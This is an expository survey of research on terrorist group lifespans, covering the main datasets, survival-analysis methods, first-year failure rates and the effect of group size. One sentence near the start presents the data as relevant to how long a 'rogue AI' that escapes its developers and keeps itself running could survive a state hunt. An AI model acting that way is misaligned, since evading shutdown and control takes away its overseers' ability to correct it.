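# How long terrorist organizations last and what predicts their survival

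## Defining and measuring a group's lifespan

Political scientists and economists estimate how long groups that take up terrorism survive, and which features of a group, its allies and rivals, and the state it fights lengthen or shorten its life. Lifespans vary widely. Gracchus Babeuf, a French group, carried out several attacks in 1990 and 1991 to protest against the first Gulf War and then gave up terrorism. The African National Congress (ANC) in South Africa turned to terrorism in the 1960s and made its last attack in 1989.

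When Jones and Libicki (2008) assembled a list of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 for *How Terrorist Groups End*, they found almost no earlier work that covered more than a handful of groups. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, noted that if most groups soon disappear, killing or capturing their leaders may often be unnecessary. Records of how long terrorist groups last are also relevant to how long a rogue AI might last, meaning an AI system that acts outside its developers' authority and keeps itself running against their will, because states would hunt such a system as they hunt terrorist groups.

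### What counts as a terrorist group

A terrorist group is a non-state organization with some command structure that uses violence against noncombatants for political ends. This definition follows the wording of Jones and Libicki. It excludes governments because, as they argue, states have different resources and incentives and answer to different pressures. The command structure may be loose, but requiring one excludes lone attackers. The definition also excludes gangs that kill for profit and guerrilla forces that fight only soldiers.

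Jones and Libicki include any insurgent force that used terrorism, even if terrorism was not its main activity, so their list ranges from tiny circles of activists to guerrilla armies with more than 10,000 members.

Phillips (2014), in *What is a terrorist group?*, argued for an inclusive definition much like the one above, but other researchers use different ones. Some datasets are broader and include any organization that has ever used terrorism. Narrower ones include only groups that rely mainly on terrorism, or only groups that hold no territory. In a blog post comparing nine studies, Phillips showed that these choices greatly affect measured lifespans: the average group lasted 2 years in one dataset, 21 in another and around 11 in several. Average lifespans were longer in smaller datasets. The 21-year average comes from the US government's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations, which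 has strict entry criteria and contains mostly durable groups.

A narrow list can also hide what predicts survival. Durable groups tend to be large and to have allies. If nearly every group on a list has these traits, researchers have few small or isolated groups to compare them with and may wrongly conclude that size and alliances don't matter.

### Dating the start and the end

In the RAND study, Jones and Libicki measured a group's lifespan from the year of the first evidence that it existed and was committed to violence to the year of the first evidence that it no longer existed or no longer used terrorism. It did not matter why attacks under the group's name had stopped. Security forces might have captured or killed most of its members, the group might have signed a peace agreement or turned to nonviolent means, or its members might have left to join or found other groups.

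Under these rules, the ANC lasted less than three decades as a terrorist group. It was founded in 1912, but its measured lifespan starts only in the 1960s, when it took up violence. That lifespan ends around 1990, when the ANC became a legal political actor, even though it went on to govern the country. The measure covers only a group's violent period, which can end in defeat, a negotiated settlement or victory.

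Recording only the calendar years in which groups start and end makes their lifespans somewhat imprecise. A group that starts and ends in 2001 may have lasted a week or eleven months, while one that starts in 2001 and ends in 2002 may have lasted a few days or nearly two years. The first-year failure rate therefore means the share of groups that last one year or less, which is about as fine a distinction as the records allow.

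Larger errors come from deciding which events belong to which group. In *Patterns of Collective Desistance from Terrorism*, Miller writes that anyone making such a count must define what qualifies as a perpetrator organization and what qualifies as its stopping.

Aliases can make groups seem shorter-lived than they are. The incident records at RAND, an American research institute, list the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba also as Lashkar-e-Toiba and LeT, and give the Kurdistan Workers' Party two names as well. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2012), in *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations*, checked the names by hand and merged such variants. Without this step, an alias that appears in only one attack report is counted as a group that lasted one day. Suppose that 30 of 100 real groups end within a year. If the data also include 20 aliases, each used once, the first-year failure rate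 rises from 30 percent to 42 percent, although the real groups are unchanged. The same thing happens when a lone attacker claims his attack for an invented organization, or when a coder lists a cell separately from its parent group.

The second problem is how to count a lull in attacks. The Basque group ETA, Peru's Shining Path and Colombia's Ejército Popular de Liberación all suspended their attacks for a year or more without disbanding. Gaibulloev and Sandler point out that some earlier studies treated such a pause as the end of the group and its return as the start of a new one. Suppose a group attacks every year from 1980 to 1984, stops for two years, and attacks again from 1987 to 1995. It has existed for 16 calendar years, but a coder who looks only at attacks would record two groups, one lasting 5 years and the other 9.

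Mergers and splits are harder to code, because the right choice depends on what is being studied. In September 2006 the Algerian group GSPC formally joined al-Qaeda, and it later renamed itself al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb. Going strictly by name, a researcher would record one group ending and another beginning, though much the same people went on fighting the same government. Splits are common enough to change the totals. Of the 648 groups in the RAND study, 244 were still active in 2006, 136 had splintered, and 268 had ended with most members also giving up terrorism. Splintering accounts for 136 of the 404 endings, or 34 percent (the book's own note gives 28). Jones and Libicki count these 136 groups as ended but exclude them when they ask how terrorism ends, since the members carried on elsewhere. A researcher interested in the violence rather than the organization would follow the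 members instead, and would find a third fewer endings over the same years of recorded activity.

### The main sources of data

Four collections supply most of the numbers. Three of them are lists of attacks, from which researchers work out the lives of the groups.

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD), maintained by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers domestic and international attacks since 1970. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2016), the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security agency, collected the incidents from 1970 to 1997, and other institutes collected the later ones. Attacks were recorded as they happened until 1997 and again after 2007, but those in between were added later, and START warns that some media sources had disappeared by then. An obscure group that struck once in 2000 is therefore presumably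 easier to miss than one that struck once in 1990. START publishes no official list of groups, so researchers build their own, and Phillips found three versions with between 2,103 and 2,437 names. The GTD also includes attacks by drug cartels, which few people would call terrorist groups.

RAND built the RAND-MIPT incident database with the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. It covers international incidents from 1968, but RAND began adding domestic ones only in 1998, so a group that attacked only at home in the 1970s may be missing. Jones and Libicki drew their 648 groups mainly from this database and added each group's goals, ideology and peak size (the largest membership on record), along with how it ended. Later researchers have reused their list many times.

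ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events) covers only transnational attacks, meaning that the attackers, victims, place or consequences cross a border. It includes the attacks of September 11, 2001, but not the Oklahoma City bombing. In *On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations*, Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer identified 1,414 organizations from ITERATE's more than 16,000 incidents between 1968 and 2007. They measured a group's lifespan by its attacks, so a group whose members stay together but stop attacking has, in their words, effectively "died out" of the data. A group that continues bombing at home but stops its transnational attacks would also disappear. ITERATE has no information on membership or leadership, so it cannot be used to study group size.

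The newest of the four was built as a list of groups from the start. *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016* (Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2020) describes 760 groups that carried out attacks in those years. It gives each group's start date, duration, ideology, main goals, base country, peak size and type of ending, among other things. It links the groups to attacks in the GTD, whereas most earlier lists of this kind relied on RAND.

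These differences show up in the results, with first-year failure rates ranging from 25 to 74 percent across the eight datasets that Phillips compared in 2017. Long lists probably include some names that were never separate groups, and short lists probably miss some real but short-lived groups. No one has an independent count that would show which error is larger.

### Estimating survival when some groups are still active

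Even with perfect dates, researchers can't measure the full lifespan of a group that hasn't ended. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's sample of 586 groups, 371 had ended by 2007 and 215 were still active. A group that formed in 1999 and was still active in 2007 has a lifespan of at least eight years. Statisticians call such a lifespan censored, meaning that only its minimum is known.

Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for patients and engineers use for machine parts, deals with such cases. It uses two quantities. The survival function, S(t), is the share of groups still active at age t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard is the chance that a group ends in a given period, provided it has lasted until then. If 100 groups reach age five and 8 of them end during the following year, the hazard for that year is 8 percent, regardless of how many groups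 ended earlier.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate the survival function from censored data. At each age when one or more groups end, researchers count the groups that were active and under observation just before that age, calculate the share that survived it, and multiply the running survival estimate by that share. A censored group counts as at risk until observation stops, then leaves the count without being treated as having ended.

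Six invented groups illustrate the procedure. Four end, after 1, 1, 4 and 9 years. The other two are still active when the data stop, at ages 3 and 12.

| Age in years | Groups at risk | Groups that end | Share that get through | Kaplan-Meier estimate of S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.44 × 1/2 = 0.22 |

Censoring first affects the curve at the age 4 step. Four groups outlived their first year, but observation of one stopped at age 3, so only three were at risk at age 4. The group that reached age 12 never produces a step, but including it keeps the curve at 0.22 after the ninth year. Without that group, the curve would fall to zero.

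Averaging only the groups whose lifespans are complete gives (1 + 1 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 3.75 years. This method systematically underestimates lifespan because long-lived groups are the most likely to be still active when the data stop, so leaving out active groups removes long lifespans in particular. In the example, it leaves out the group that has already outlasted all the others. Counting the two surviving groups as if they ended on the last day of the data raises the average to 5 years, which is only a minimum. The area under the Kaplan-Meier curve gives an average of about 5.9 years lived within the first 12, not counting any years the oldest group survives beyond that.

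The curve can also be used to estimate how likely a group that has already reached a certain age is to survive longer. A group still active after year 4 has a 50 percent chance of outlasting year 9 (S(9) / S(4) = 0.22 / 0.44), compared with 22 percent for a new group.

The right-hand end of a survival curve is less reliable because it rests on few groups. The last step in the example depends on one ending among two groups, and real curves often have nearly as few groups left by that point. The method also assumes that censored groups go on to face the same hazard as other groups of their age. This is reasonable when the data stop for everyone in 2006 or 2007, but less so if coders tend to keep listing dormant groups as active.

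The hazard can change as groups age. In the Weibull curve that Blomberg and colleagues fitted, it falls with age if the number p is below 1, rises if p is above 1, and stays constant if p equals 1. A falling hazard does not prove that individual groups become tougher. If half of all new groups are fragile and half are robust, the fragile ones end first, so the hazard among the rest falls even though no single group has changed.

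### Comparing one kind of group with another

To ask whether large groups outlast small ones, a researcher needs a way to relate the hazard to a group's traits. The usual tool is the proportional-hazards model. It starts from a baseline hazard, which may take any shape over a group's life, and assumes that a trait multiplies this hazard by the same factor at every age. That factor is the hazard ratio (HR): how many times higher or lower the hazard is for groups with the trait, other measured traits being equal. An HR of 2 means twice the hazard at every age, and an HR of 0.5 means half. If S₀(t) is the baseline survival function and x stands for the group's traits, then

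S(t|x) = S₀(t)^HR

The hazard ratio goes into the exponent because survival is a matter of getting through one period after another. A group with twice the hazard has, in effect, to survive every stretch of time twice over, so its chance is the baseline chance squared. Half the hazard gives the square root. With the curve from the six invented groups as the baseline, the results are these:

| Age in years | HR = 0.5 | Baseline (HR = 1) | HR = 2 |
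|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Halving the hazard raises a group's chance of survival by an amount that depends on age, not by a fixed factor of two. It adds 15 percentage points to the chance of surviving to age 1 and more than doubles the chance of surviving to age 9. When a single model covers several traits, their hazard ratios multiply, so a group with one trait at 0.5 and another at 1.5 has a combined ratio of 0.75.

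The weak point of a proportional hazards model is its assumption that a factor changes a group's risk of ending by the same ratio at every age. If a foreign sponsor protects a group in its first two years and makes little difference afterwards, no single ratio describes the sponsor's effect. An estimate that averages over all ages will understate the protection early on and overstate it later.

Some studies report measures other than hazard ratios. Gaibulloev and Sandler recorded whether each group ended in each year of its life, then estimated how each trait changes the chance of ending in a given year. This kind of model (a discrete-time logit) yields odds ratios, which are close to hazard ratios when few groups end in any one year. If the yearly chance of ending is 6 percent for one type of group and 3 percent for another, the hazard ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.06. Blomberg and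 colleagues report how many years a factor adds to the median group's life, which cannot go into the formula without conversion.

### When long life produces its own supposed causes

A hazard ratio describes a difference between groups but doesn't establish that the trait causes it. Group size is the best example of this problem. Peak size was the only trait clearly related to duration in the RAND study's regression. Size could plausibly protect a group, since more members bring more money and skills, and the police need longer to arrest them all. But Jones and Libicki themselves point out that lasting longer may instead make a group larger, because it has more time to recruit.

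Two hypothetical groups each gain 50 members a year and never lose any. Police break up one after 2 years, thanks to a lucky tip, and the other after 20, so their peak sizes are 100 and 1,000. In a dataset, the larger group lasts ten times as long, even though its size did not help it survive. The supposed cause of long life may itself result from long life, a problem called endogeneity. Size and survival may also rise together because of a hidden third factor, without either causing the other. Wide popular support, for example, may both bring in recruits and protect the group from informers.

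A common partial remedy is to relate a group's fate in one year to conditions in the year before. Gaibulloev and Sandler did this for every factor that varied over time, and some of their results changed. Military spending in a group's home country, for example, no longer had a significant link to the group's survival. This remedy doesn't work for peak size, which is a single number for the group's whole life and so has no earlier value to use. A sounder test would record membership at a fixed early age, such as the end of the second year, and count survival only from then. The RAND list and the EDTG both record peak size, so hazard ratios for size based on either one probably overstate how much size protects a group.

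## Setting the base rate for survival

A forecaster who knows only that a group has just appeared needs a base rate, the survival rate of groups in general. For about 25 years, many terrorism researchers relied on the claim that 90 percent of groups last less than a year. The political scientist David Rapoport made that claim in a 1992 encyclopedia article, before any global dataset of terrorist groups existed.

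### The 90 percent claim

Rapoport, contrasting modern terrorist groups with ancient ones, wrote that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" of modern groups last less than a year. He added that nearly half of those that survive their first year are gone by the tenth. These estimates imply that slightly more than 5 percent of groups reach a tenth year.

Phillips found dozens of studies that repeated the claim. Bruce Hoffman's *Inside Terrorism*, a classic of the field, gives 90 percent as Rapoport's estimate but omits the "perhaps". One study raised the figure to "well over 90 percent". Some authors cited the claim second-hand, and a few gave no source. Audrey Cronin, a scholar of how terrorism ends, repeated it but suggested that it needed updating. Researchers often used the claim to justify studying why groups survive or fail. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Suttmoeller, Chermak and Freilich, 2016),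 for example, starts from the short lives of most groups and examines which factors led American far-right groups to disband early. A few authors noticed that their own data contradicted the 90 percent figure but mentioned this only in footnotes or endnotes.

Rapoport narrowed the claim in the encyclopedia's 2004 edition. He applied the 90 percent figure only to left-wing groups of what he calls the third wave, the generation most active in the 1970s and 1980s, and gave no figure for groups in general. Most scholars who cite the 1992 article missed the change. The figure looks too high even for left-wing groups, since between 29 and 67 percent of them failed in their first year in the four datasets that record ideology.

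### Phillips's test on eight datasets

Phillips tested the original claim on the eight largest datasets meant to cover every terrorist group in the world. He left out datasets that include only groups with a minimum number of attacks, because that rule removes short-lived groups.

The previous section described several of the eight. Among the others, Jodi Vittori's is a random sample of 100 groups from 897 names in the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which relied largely on RAND's incident records. Laura Dugan compiled a list from the GTD and later refined and extended the list with Joseph Young.

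| Dataset | Groups | Years covered | Source of data | Groups lasting one year or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 648 | 1968–2006 | RAND | 25% |
| Vittori | 100, sampled from 897 | 1968–2007 | RAND | 59% |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 1,414, transnational attackers only | 1968–2007 | ITERATE | 67% |
| Dugan | 2,103 | 1970–2007 | GTD | 74% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 586 | 1970–2007 | RAND, Jones and Libicki | 26% |
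| Phillips | 633 | 1987–2005 | RAND and GTD | 28% |
| Young and Dugan | 2,223 | 1970–2010 | GTD | 68% |
| Miller | 2,437 | 1970–2013 | GTD | 71% |
| Mean of the eight | | | | 52% |

No dataset comes close to 90 percent, and even the highest rate, 74 percent, may be slightly too high. It comes from dividing the 1,493 groups that Dugan counted as active for less than a year by 2,013, the total in the text of Phillips's article. The total in his table is 2,103, which would make the rate 71 percent.

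The mean of 52 percent gives each dataset equal weight, although three of them are versions of the GTD. Counting the GTD once, at 71 percent, lowers the mean to 46 percent. Phillips also tried dropping the three datasets with the longest lifespans (Jones and Libicki's, Gaibulloev and Sandler's, and his own), which raises the mean to 68 percent.

Three of the eight datasets have rates between 25 and 28 percent, and the other five have rates between 59 and 74 percent. The mean of about 50 percent is a reasonable summary of the disagreement, but it doesn't match any of the datasets, so a forecaster needs to know why the two clusters differ.

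### Why the datasets disagree

The lists differ much more in how many brief groups they include than in how many longer-lived ones. Multiplying each rate by the number of groups gives between about 150 and 1,730 groups that lasted a year or less across the seven full lists (leaving out Vittori's sample), but only between about 430 and 710 that lasted longer. Jones and Libicki list about 160 brief groups and 490 longer-lived ones, while Miller lists about 1,730 and 710.

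The shorter lists probably understate the first-year failure rate. A small group that planted one bomb and dissolved leaves few traces, so a researcher who needs to establish each group's goals, size and ending is likely to overlook it. The longer lists inflate the rate by counting aliases, cells and invented names as separate groups. The drug cartels in the GTD are unlikely to explain the short lifespans in its data, since the Medellín, Cali and Gulf cartels operated for years.

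The three lowest rates all come from datasets that use RAND data, and the three highest come from the GTD. But the data source can't fully explain the difference, because Vittori also used RAND data and found a rate of 59 percent. Chance doesn't explain that rate either, because the margin of error with 100 groups is about 10 percentage points in each direction, so the rate in the full list of 897 names was very probably above 49 percent. That list was also much longer than the 648 groups of Jones and Libicki or the 586 of Gaibulloev and Sandler, who merged variant names. How strictly researchers define a separate group seems to matter at least as much as which incident records they use. The dataset that Hou and colleagues published after Phillips's comparison also supports this, since it draws on the GTD's attacks but contains only 760 groups.

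If half of Miller's 1,730 brief groups were not separate groups, the first-year failure rate would fall from 71 to 55 percent. About 86 percent of them would have to be not separate groups for the rate to fall to Jones and Libicki's 25 percent. The list would have to be missing about 4,600 groups that lasted less than a year for the rate to rise to 90 percent.

The data probably omit some groups, because many attacks have no known perpetrator, including 35 percent of those in the ITERATE sample. Blomberg and colleagues compared these with the attributed attacks by period, region, national income and type of government, found similar patterns, and concluded that leaving them out causes little bias. But that comparison doesn't measure how long the unknown attackers lasted. People who attack once and vanish may well be harder to identify than established organizations, which would make the true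 first-year failure rate higher than the recorded one.

### Groups that attack only once

Many of the short-lived groups carried out only one attack. More than half of the 1,414 organizations in the ITERATE data did so. Blomberg and colleagues call these groups "one-hit wonders" and those that attacked repeatedly "recidivists". Some one-attack groups never intended to last. The four men who bombed London's transport network in July 2005 died in the attack, and a first-year failure rate would include them even though they had carried out their plan.

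In the whole sample, a group's risk of ending falls steeply in the first year and then more slowly. The published median lifespan is 2 years for all organizations and 4 years for repeat attackers. Both medians are probably too high for a typical organization, likely because they come from records in which a long-lived group appears more than once. Phillips found that 67 percent of the groups in the same dataset lasted a year or less, which would put the overall median at no more than one year.

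Blomberg and colleagues also estimated p, the Weibull parameter that sets how the hazard changes with age. The hazard at age t is proportional to t^(p−1), so it rises with age if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1. For all organizations, p was between 0.96 and 0.98 in three of their four models covering 1968 to 2007, and 1.03 in the fourth, which included every control variable. For repeat attackers, it was between 1.25 and 1.36. The hazard at age 10 is 9 percent lower than at age 1 if p is 0.96, and 78 percent higher if p is 1.25. By these estimates, repeat attackers become more likely to stop as they get older. The researchers compare this to ordinary firms, which lose their original managers and fall behind in technology.

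Part of this rise is an artifact. A group counts as a repeat attacker only if it survived long enough to attack again, so removing the one-attack groups also removes most of the early endings. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that this step raises p by construction. Their estimates are stronger evidence that one-attack groups cause most of the early fall in the hazard than that groups become more likely to end as they age.

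A high first-year failure rate is the right starting point for a group that has attacked only once, because a forecaster can't yet tell whether it is a new organization or a name that will never appear again. Much of the reason for that high rate no longer applies once the group attacks a second time.

### The chance of reaching a tenth year

Phillips also checked Rapoport's claim that nearly half of the groups that survive their first year end before their tenth. The share that did so was 62 percent in Jones and Libicki's dataset, 58 percent in his own, 78 percent in Dugan's and 35 percent in Gaibulloev and Sandler's. He concluded that the claim has some support, although three of the four figures are above half and one is below.

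These figures also give the share of all groups that reach a tenth year. In terms of the survival function,

S(10) = S(1) × S(10)/S(1)

In Jones and Libicki's data, 75 percent of terrorist groups survive their first year and 38 percent of those reach their tenth, so the ten-year survival rate is about 29 percent (0.75 × 0.38).

The average yearly hazard after the first year follows from the same numbers. If a share s of first-year survivors is still active nine years later, and the hazard h is the same in each of those years, then (1 − h)⁹ = s, so

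h = 1 − s^(1/9)

With s = 0.38, h is about 10 percent a year.

| Dataset | Outlast year one | Share of those that reach year ten | Share of all groups that reach year ten | Hazard in year one | Average yearly hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 75% | 38% | 29% | 25% | 10% |
| Phillips | 72% | 42% | 30% | 28% | 9% |
| Dugan | 26% | 22% | 6% | 74% | 15% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 74% | 65% | 48% | 26% | 5% |

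Dugan's 6 percent is close to the 5 percent that Rapoport's two estimates imply. It is probably too low, and the many brief names on the list are only part of the reason. A longer list should contain at least as many groups that lasted a decade as a shorter one covering nearly the same years. But 6 percent of Dugan's 2,103 groups is about 120, compared with about 185 in Jones and Libicki's data and 280 in Gaibulloev and Sandler's. The GTD presumably shortens the lifespans of some long-lived groups, either because it lists them under several names or because it records only their attacks and not the years before and after.

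The difference between the Jones and Libicki dataset and the Gaibulloev and Sandler dataset is harder to explain. The second draws on the first, and their first-year rates are almost the same, yet 29 percent of groups reach a tenth year in one and 48 percent in the other. Phillips doesn't discuss this gap. The share of groups still active when the data end doesn't explain it, because that share is 38 percent in one and 37 percent in the other.

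All four ten-year figures may be too low because of censoring. Phillips notes that a proper test would use only groups founded at least nine years before the end of the data, which would shrink the samples considerably, but he doesn't report applying this restriction. Suppose that of 100 groups that outlast their first year, 40 reach their tenth year, 40 end before then, and 20 are still active but younger than ten. Counting the 20 as failures gives a ten-year share of 40 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. If the published figures contain this error, the yearly hazards in the table are too high, and the hazard falls more after the first year than it appears to.

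Coarse dating has the opposite effect, since "one year or less" may cover nearly two years of a group's life. In the extreme case, if it always covered two full years, the yearly hazard in Jones and Libicki's data would be 13 percent during those two years and 11 percent during the following eight. The gap nearly disappears there but remains clear in the other three datasets. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's, for instance, the hazard still falls from 14 to 5 percent.

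### Whether age protects groups

The hazard may fall because groups become harder to destroy with age, as their members learn to avoid the police and build up money, weapons and contacts. Or it may fall only because weak groups end first.

The first-year and ten-year figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 17 percent of Jones and Libicki's groups were certain to end within a year, and the other 83 percent had a 10 percent chance of ending each year, including the first. About 25 percent of all groups would then end in the first year and 10 percent of the remainder in each later year, which matches the data even though no group became less likely to end as it aged. Dugan's figures fit the same account if 69 percent of the groups were certain to end within a year and the rest had a constant 15 percent chance of ending each year.

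Evidence on how groups begin gives some support to the second explanation, because durable groups already look different when they are young. In a separate study of attack patterns, Miller found that the speed and scale of a group's emergence are correlated with how long it lasts. Groups whose attacks increased rapidly at the start were two to three times as likely as those with a moderate start to reach moderate or high levels of attacks per year. The more attacks a group carried out early, the more likely it was to decline slowly rather than collapse. Blomberg and colleagues also found a rising hazard among repeat attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that age strongly protects groups, although the selection problem makes this weak evidence. Neither finding rules out that groups also learn.

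Whether age itself protects groups or weak groups simply end first makes little difference to a forecast about a group of known age, because a group that has lasted five years has better prospects than a new one in either case. It matters more for a new group that is unusually strong. Such a group deserves a low hazard from its first day if weak groups simply end first, but if age itself protects groups, it has to get through the same dangerous early period as the others. It also matters for policy, because arresting members of new groups prevents many long campaigns if survival makes groups tougher, but if weak groups simply end first, many of those arrests hit groups that were about to end anyway.

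### Why long-lived groups dominate current violence

Most groups that have ever formed are gone, so the few that last account for much of the violence in any given year. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025 in its *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026). Four organizations caused 3,869 of them, or about 70 percent:

- Islamic State and its affiliates, which operated in 15 countries
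- Jamaat Nusrat al-Islam wal Muslimeen (JNIM), a jihadist coalition in the Sahel region of West Africa
- Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan, the Pakistani Taliban
- al-Shabaab in Somalia

The Pakistani Taliban and al-Shabaab have existed since the 2000s. Islamic State took its present name in 2014 but grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which dates from 2004. JNIM was less than ten years old in 2025, but older groups had merged to form it. Vision of Humanity, the institute's website, lists the ability to sustain operations over long periods among the four groups' shared traits.

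The 70 percent figure depends partly on how the institute counts organizations. It describes Islamic State as a loosely affiliated global network, and counting each affiliate separately would divide the deaths among more groups. Long-lived groups are also prominent outside the top four. Colombia's National Liberation Army (ELN) had been active for 36 years in the ITERATE data, which end in 2007. According to the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, the ELN was one of the main causes of a 70 percent rise in terrorism deaths in Colombia in 2025.

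Transnational attacks are similarly concentrated over a longer period. In Blomberg and colleagues' data, the 30 most active organizations make up 2 percent of all organizations but carried out about a fifth of all recorded incidents, and they lasted almost 22 years on average. Some of these entries are labels such as "Colombian guerrillas" that may cover several groups, which would overstate both their activity and their age. Long-lived groups also have more years to carry out attacks, so a ranking by total attacks favors them.

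Even if every group were equally violent while it was active, long-lived ones would still be overrepresented among those active today. Suppose ten groups form every year. Five last six months, four last five years and one lasts 30 years. After several decades, about 2.5 of the six-month groups, 20 of the five-year groups and 30 of the 30-year groups will be active on any given day. Half of all new groups end within a year, but they make up only 5 percent of the active ones. The 30-year groups, a tenth of those founded, make up 57 percent.

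This is why terrorist groups can look durable to an official who reads about the ones behind this month's attacks, even though a researcher who follows every new group sees most of them fail. The groups still carrying out attacks are mostly those that have lasted.

### Which base rate to use

The right base rate depends on how the forecaster learned of a group and how long it has already lasted. If the forecaster knows only a name from a claim of responsibility, the GTD-based lists are the best match because they contain many such names. If investigators have established that the group is a separate organization with identifiable members and aims, the shorter lists are a better match.

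| Question | Only a name is known | The group is an established organization |
|---|---|---|
| Will a new group end within a year? | about 70% | 25–28% |
| Will a new group reach its tenth year? | 6%, probably too low | 29–48% |
| Will a group that has outlasted its first year reach its tenth? | 22%, probably too low | 38–65% |
| Will a group between one and ten years old end in the coming year? | 15%, probably too high | 5–10% |

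When it is unclear which column applies, a first-year failure rate of about 50 percent is a sensible compromise, within a range of 25 to 74 percent. The right-hand column has its own bias toward longer-lived groups, because investigators have more time to establish that those groups exist.

A forecast for an organization that already dominates the news should start from the yearly hazard of groups of a similar age, not from the share of new groups that survive ten years. Al-Shabaab passed its tenth year long ago, so a new group's chance of getting that far doesn't indicate how much longer al-Shabaab will last. The averages in the table cover only the first ten years. Using them for older groups assumes that the hazard stays level after that, and the estimates for repeat attackers give some reason to doubt this.

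## Adjusting for size, growth and tactics

A base rate gives the same forecast for a cell of seven people and an army of 10,000. In 1984 and 1985, police arrested all seven known members of the United Freedom Front, which had claimed about ten bombings around New York City. No police force could arrest every member of an army that large, so a forecaster who learns a group's size should adjust the base rate for it.

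### How groups of different sizes end

Jones and Libicki sorted their 648 groups by peak size into four classes: fewer than 100 core members, 100 to 999, 1,000 to 9,999, and 10,000 or more. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, and only 30 were in the largest class. For each group that had ended, they chose one primary reason it ended. They also wrote case studies of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which ended through policing, the FMLN guerrillas in El Salvador, which ended through politics, and al-Qaeda in Iraq, which ended through military force.

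Of the 268 groups that ended with most members giving up terrorism, 114 (43 percent) joined the political process and 27 (10 percent) achieved their goals. Police and intelligence services broke up 107 (40 percent), and military force defeated 20 (7 percent).

How groups end varies greatly with size. Policing is quite effective against groups with fewer than 1,000 members but almost never ends larger ones. Military force ended roughly 10 percent of the groups with more than 1,000 members, but states rarely use it against smaller groups. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Large groups also tended strongly to end by entering politics, and small ones often splintered or merged into other groups.

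A small group can therefore end quickly if one investigation succeeds. A state that faces thousands of armed members usually has to negotiate or fight, and either can take years. In El Salvador, the FMLN began to disarm only after a peace agreement in 1992, by which time the Soviet collapse had reduced its outside support.

Part of the difference may come from where groups operate. Nearly 40 percent of the small groups were based in high-income countries, compared with two of the 30 largest. Rich countries tend to have capable police, which may partly explain why policing works against small groups. Jones and Libicki add that tiny groups in countries with many news outlets are more likely to get into a database built from media reports. The lists probably omit many small groups from poor countries, and how those groups ended is unknown.

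Choosing a single reason for each ending also understates the effect of policing. Jones and Libicki acknowledge that arrests and surveillance can make terrorism so burdensome that a group turns to politics, even if the police never catch its key members. The group's ending may then be classified as political.

### What the RAND regression measured

Jones and Libicki also ran a regression that researchers often cite as evidence that large groups last longer. Peak size alone explained 32 percent of the variation between groups. The other traits were the host country's income and political freedom, the group's ideology and the breadth of its goals. None of these explained more than 4 percent alone, and adding them all to size raised the total only to 34 percent.

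But the regression did not predict duration. It predicted an "outcome score" that combines how long a group lasted, whether it was still active in 2006 and how it ended. The appendix gives the rules. A group receives the square root of its age in years. If it is still active, this number is doubled, up to a maximum of 10. If it has ended, it receives 10 extra points for victory, 2 for politics or splintering, and none if police or soldiers defeated it. Applying these rules to five invented groups gives the following scores:

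| Group | Points for age | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police break it up after 16 years | 4 | none | 4 |
| Joins politics after 16 years | 4 | + 2 | 6 |
| Still active after 16 years | 4 | doubled | 8 |
| Still active after 36 years | 6 | doubled, then capped | 10 |
| Wins after 1 year | 1 | + 10 | 11 |

A group that wins within a year scores higher than one that has fought for 36 years and is still active. Because the largest groups win most often, size would correlate with this score even if large groups lasted no longer than small ones. The 32 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much size affects lifespan. The same problem weakens the book's claim that ideology, goals, national income and type of government don't correlate with duration, because that claim is based on the same score.

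### The effect of size on survival

Gaibulloev and Sandler analyzed the survival of their 586 groups, using the peak sizes, ideologies and home bases that Jones and Libicki had coded. On average, about 6 percent of active groups ended each year (371 endings in 5,820 group-years).

The coefficients in their main models imply that a group ten times as large as another has 59 to 66 percent lower odds of ending in a given year. If the smaller group had a 6 percent chance of ending that year, the larger group's chance would be between 2 and 3 percent. Size remained a significant predictor in all their checks, including one that left out the 131 groups that had won or had joined the political process.

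The effect of size was smaller when Gaibulloev and Sandler related endings to conditions in the previous year. In those models, a group ten times larger had 32 to 48 percent lower odds of ending, which would reduce a 6 percent chance to between 3 and 4 percent. The models leave out each group's first recorded year, which has no previous year, so some of the larger effect in the main models probably comes from tiny groups that vanished almost at once. But the researchers also added geographical factors to these models, so the reason for the smaller effect is uncertain. The smaller effect is safer to use for a group that has outlasted its first year.

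Both sets of estimates may still be too large, because long life may itself make groups larger. Jones and Libicki warn of this, and their warning also applies to Gaibulloev and Sandler, who use the same peak sizes. The later study handles duration better than the RAND regression, but it is not independent evidence about size.

Membership estimates for every year each group existed would reduce this problem, but they would not rule out a hidden cause such as popular support. To do that, researchers would need to find groups that suddenly lost members for a reason unrelated to their popularity, such as the chance discovery of a membership list, and compare their later survival with that of similar groups that had no such loss.

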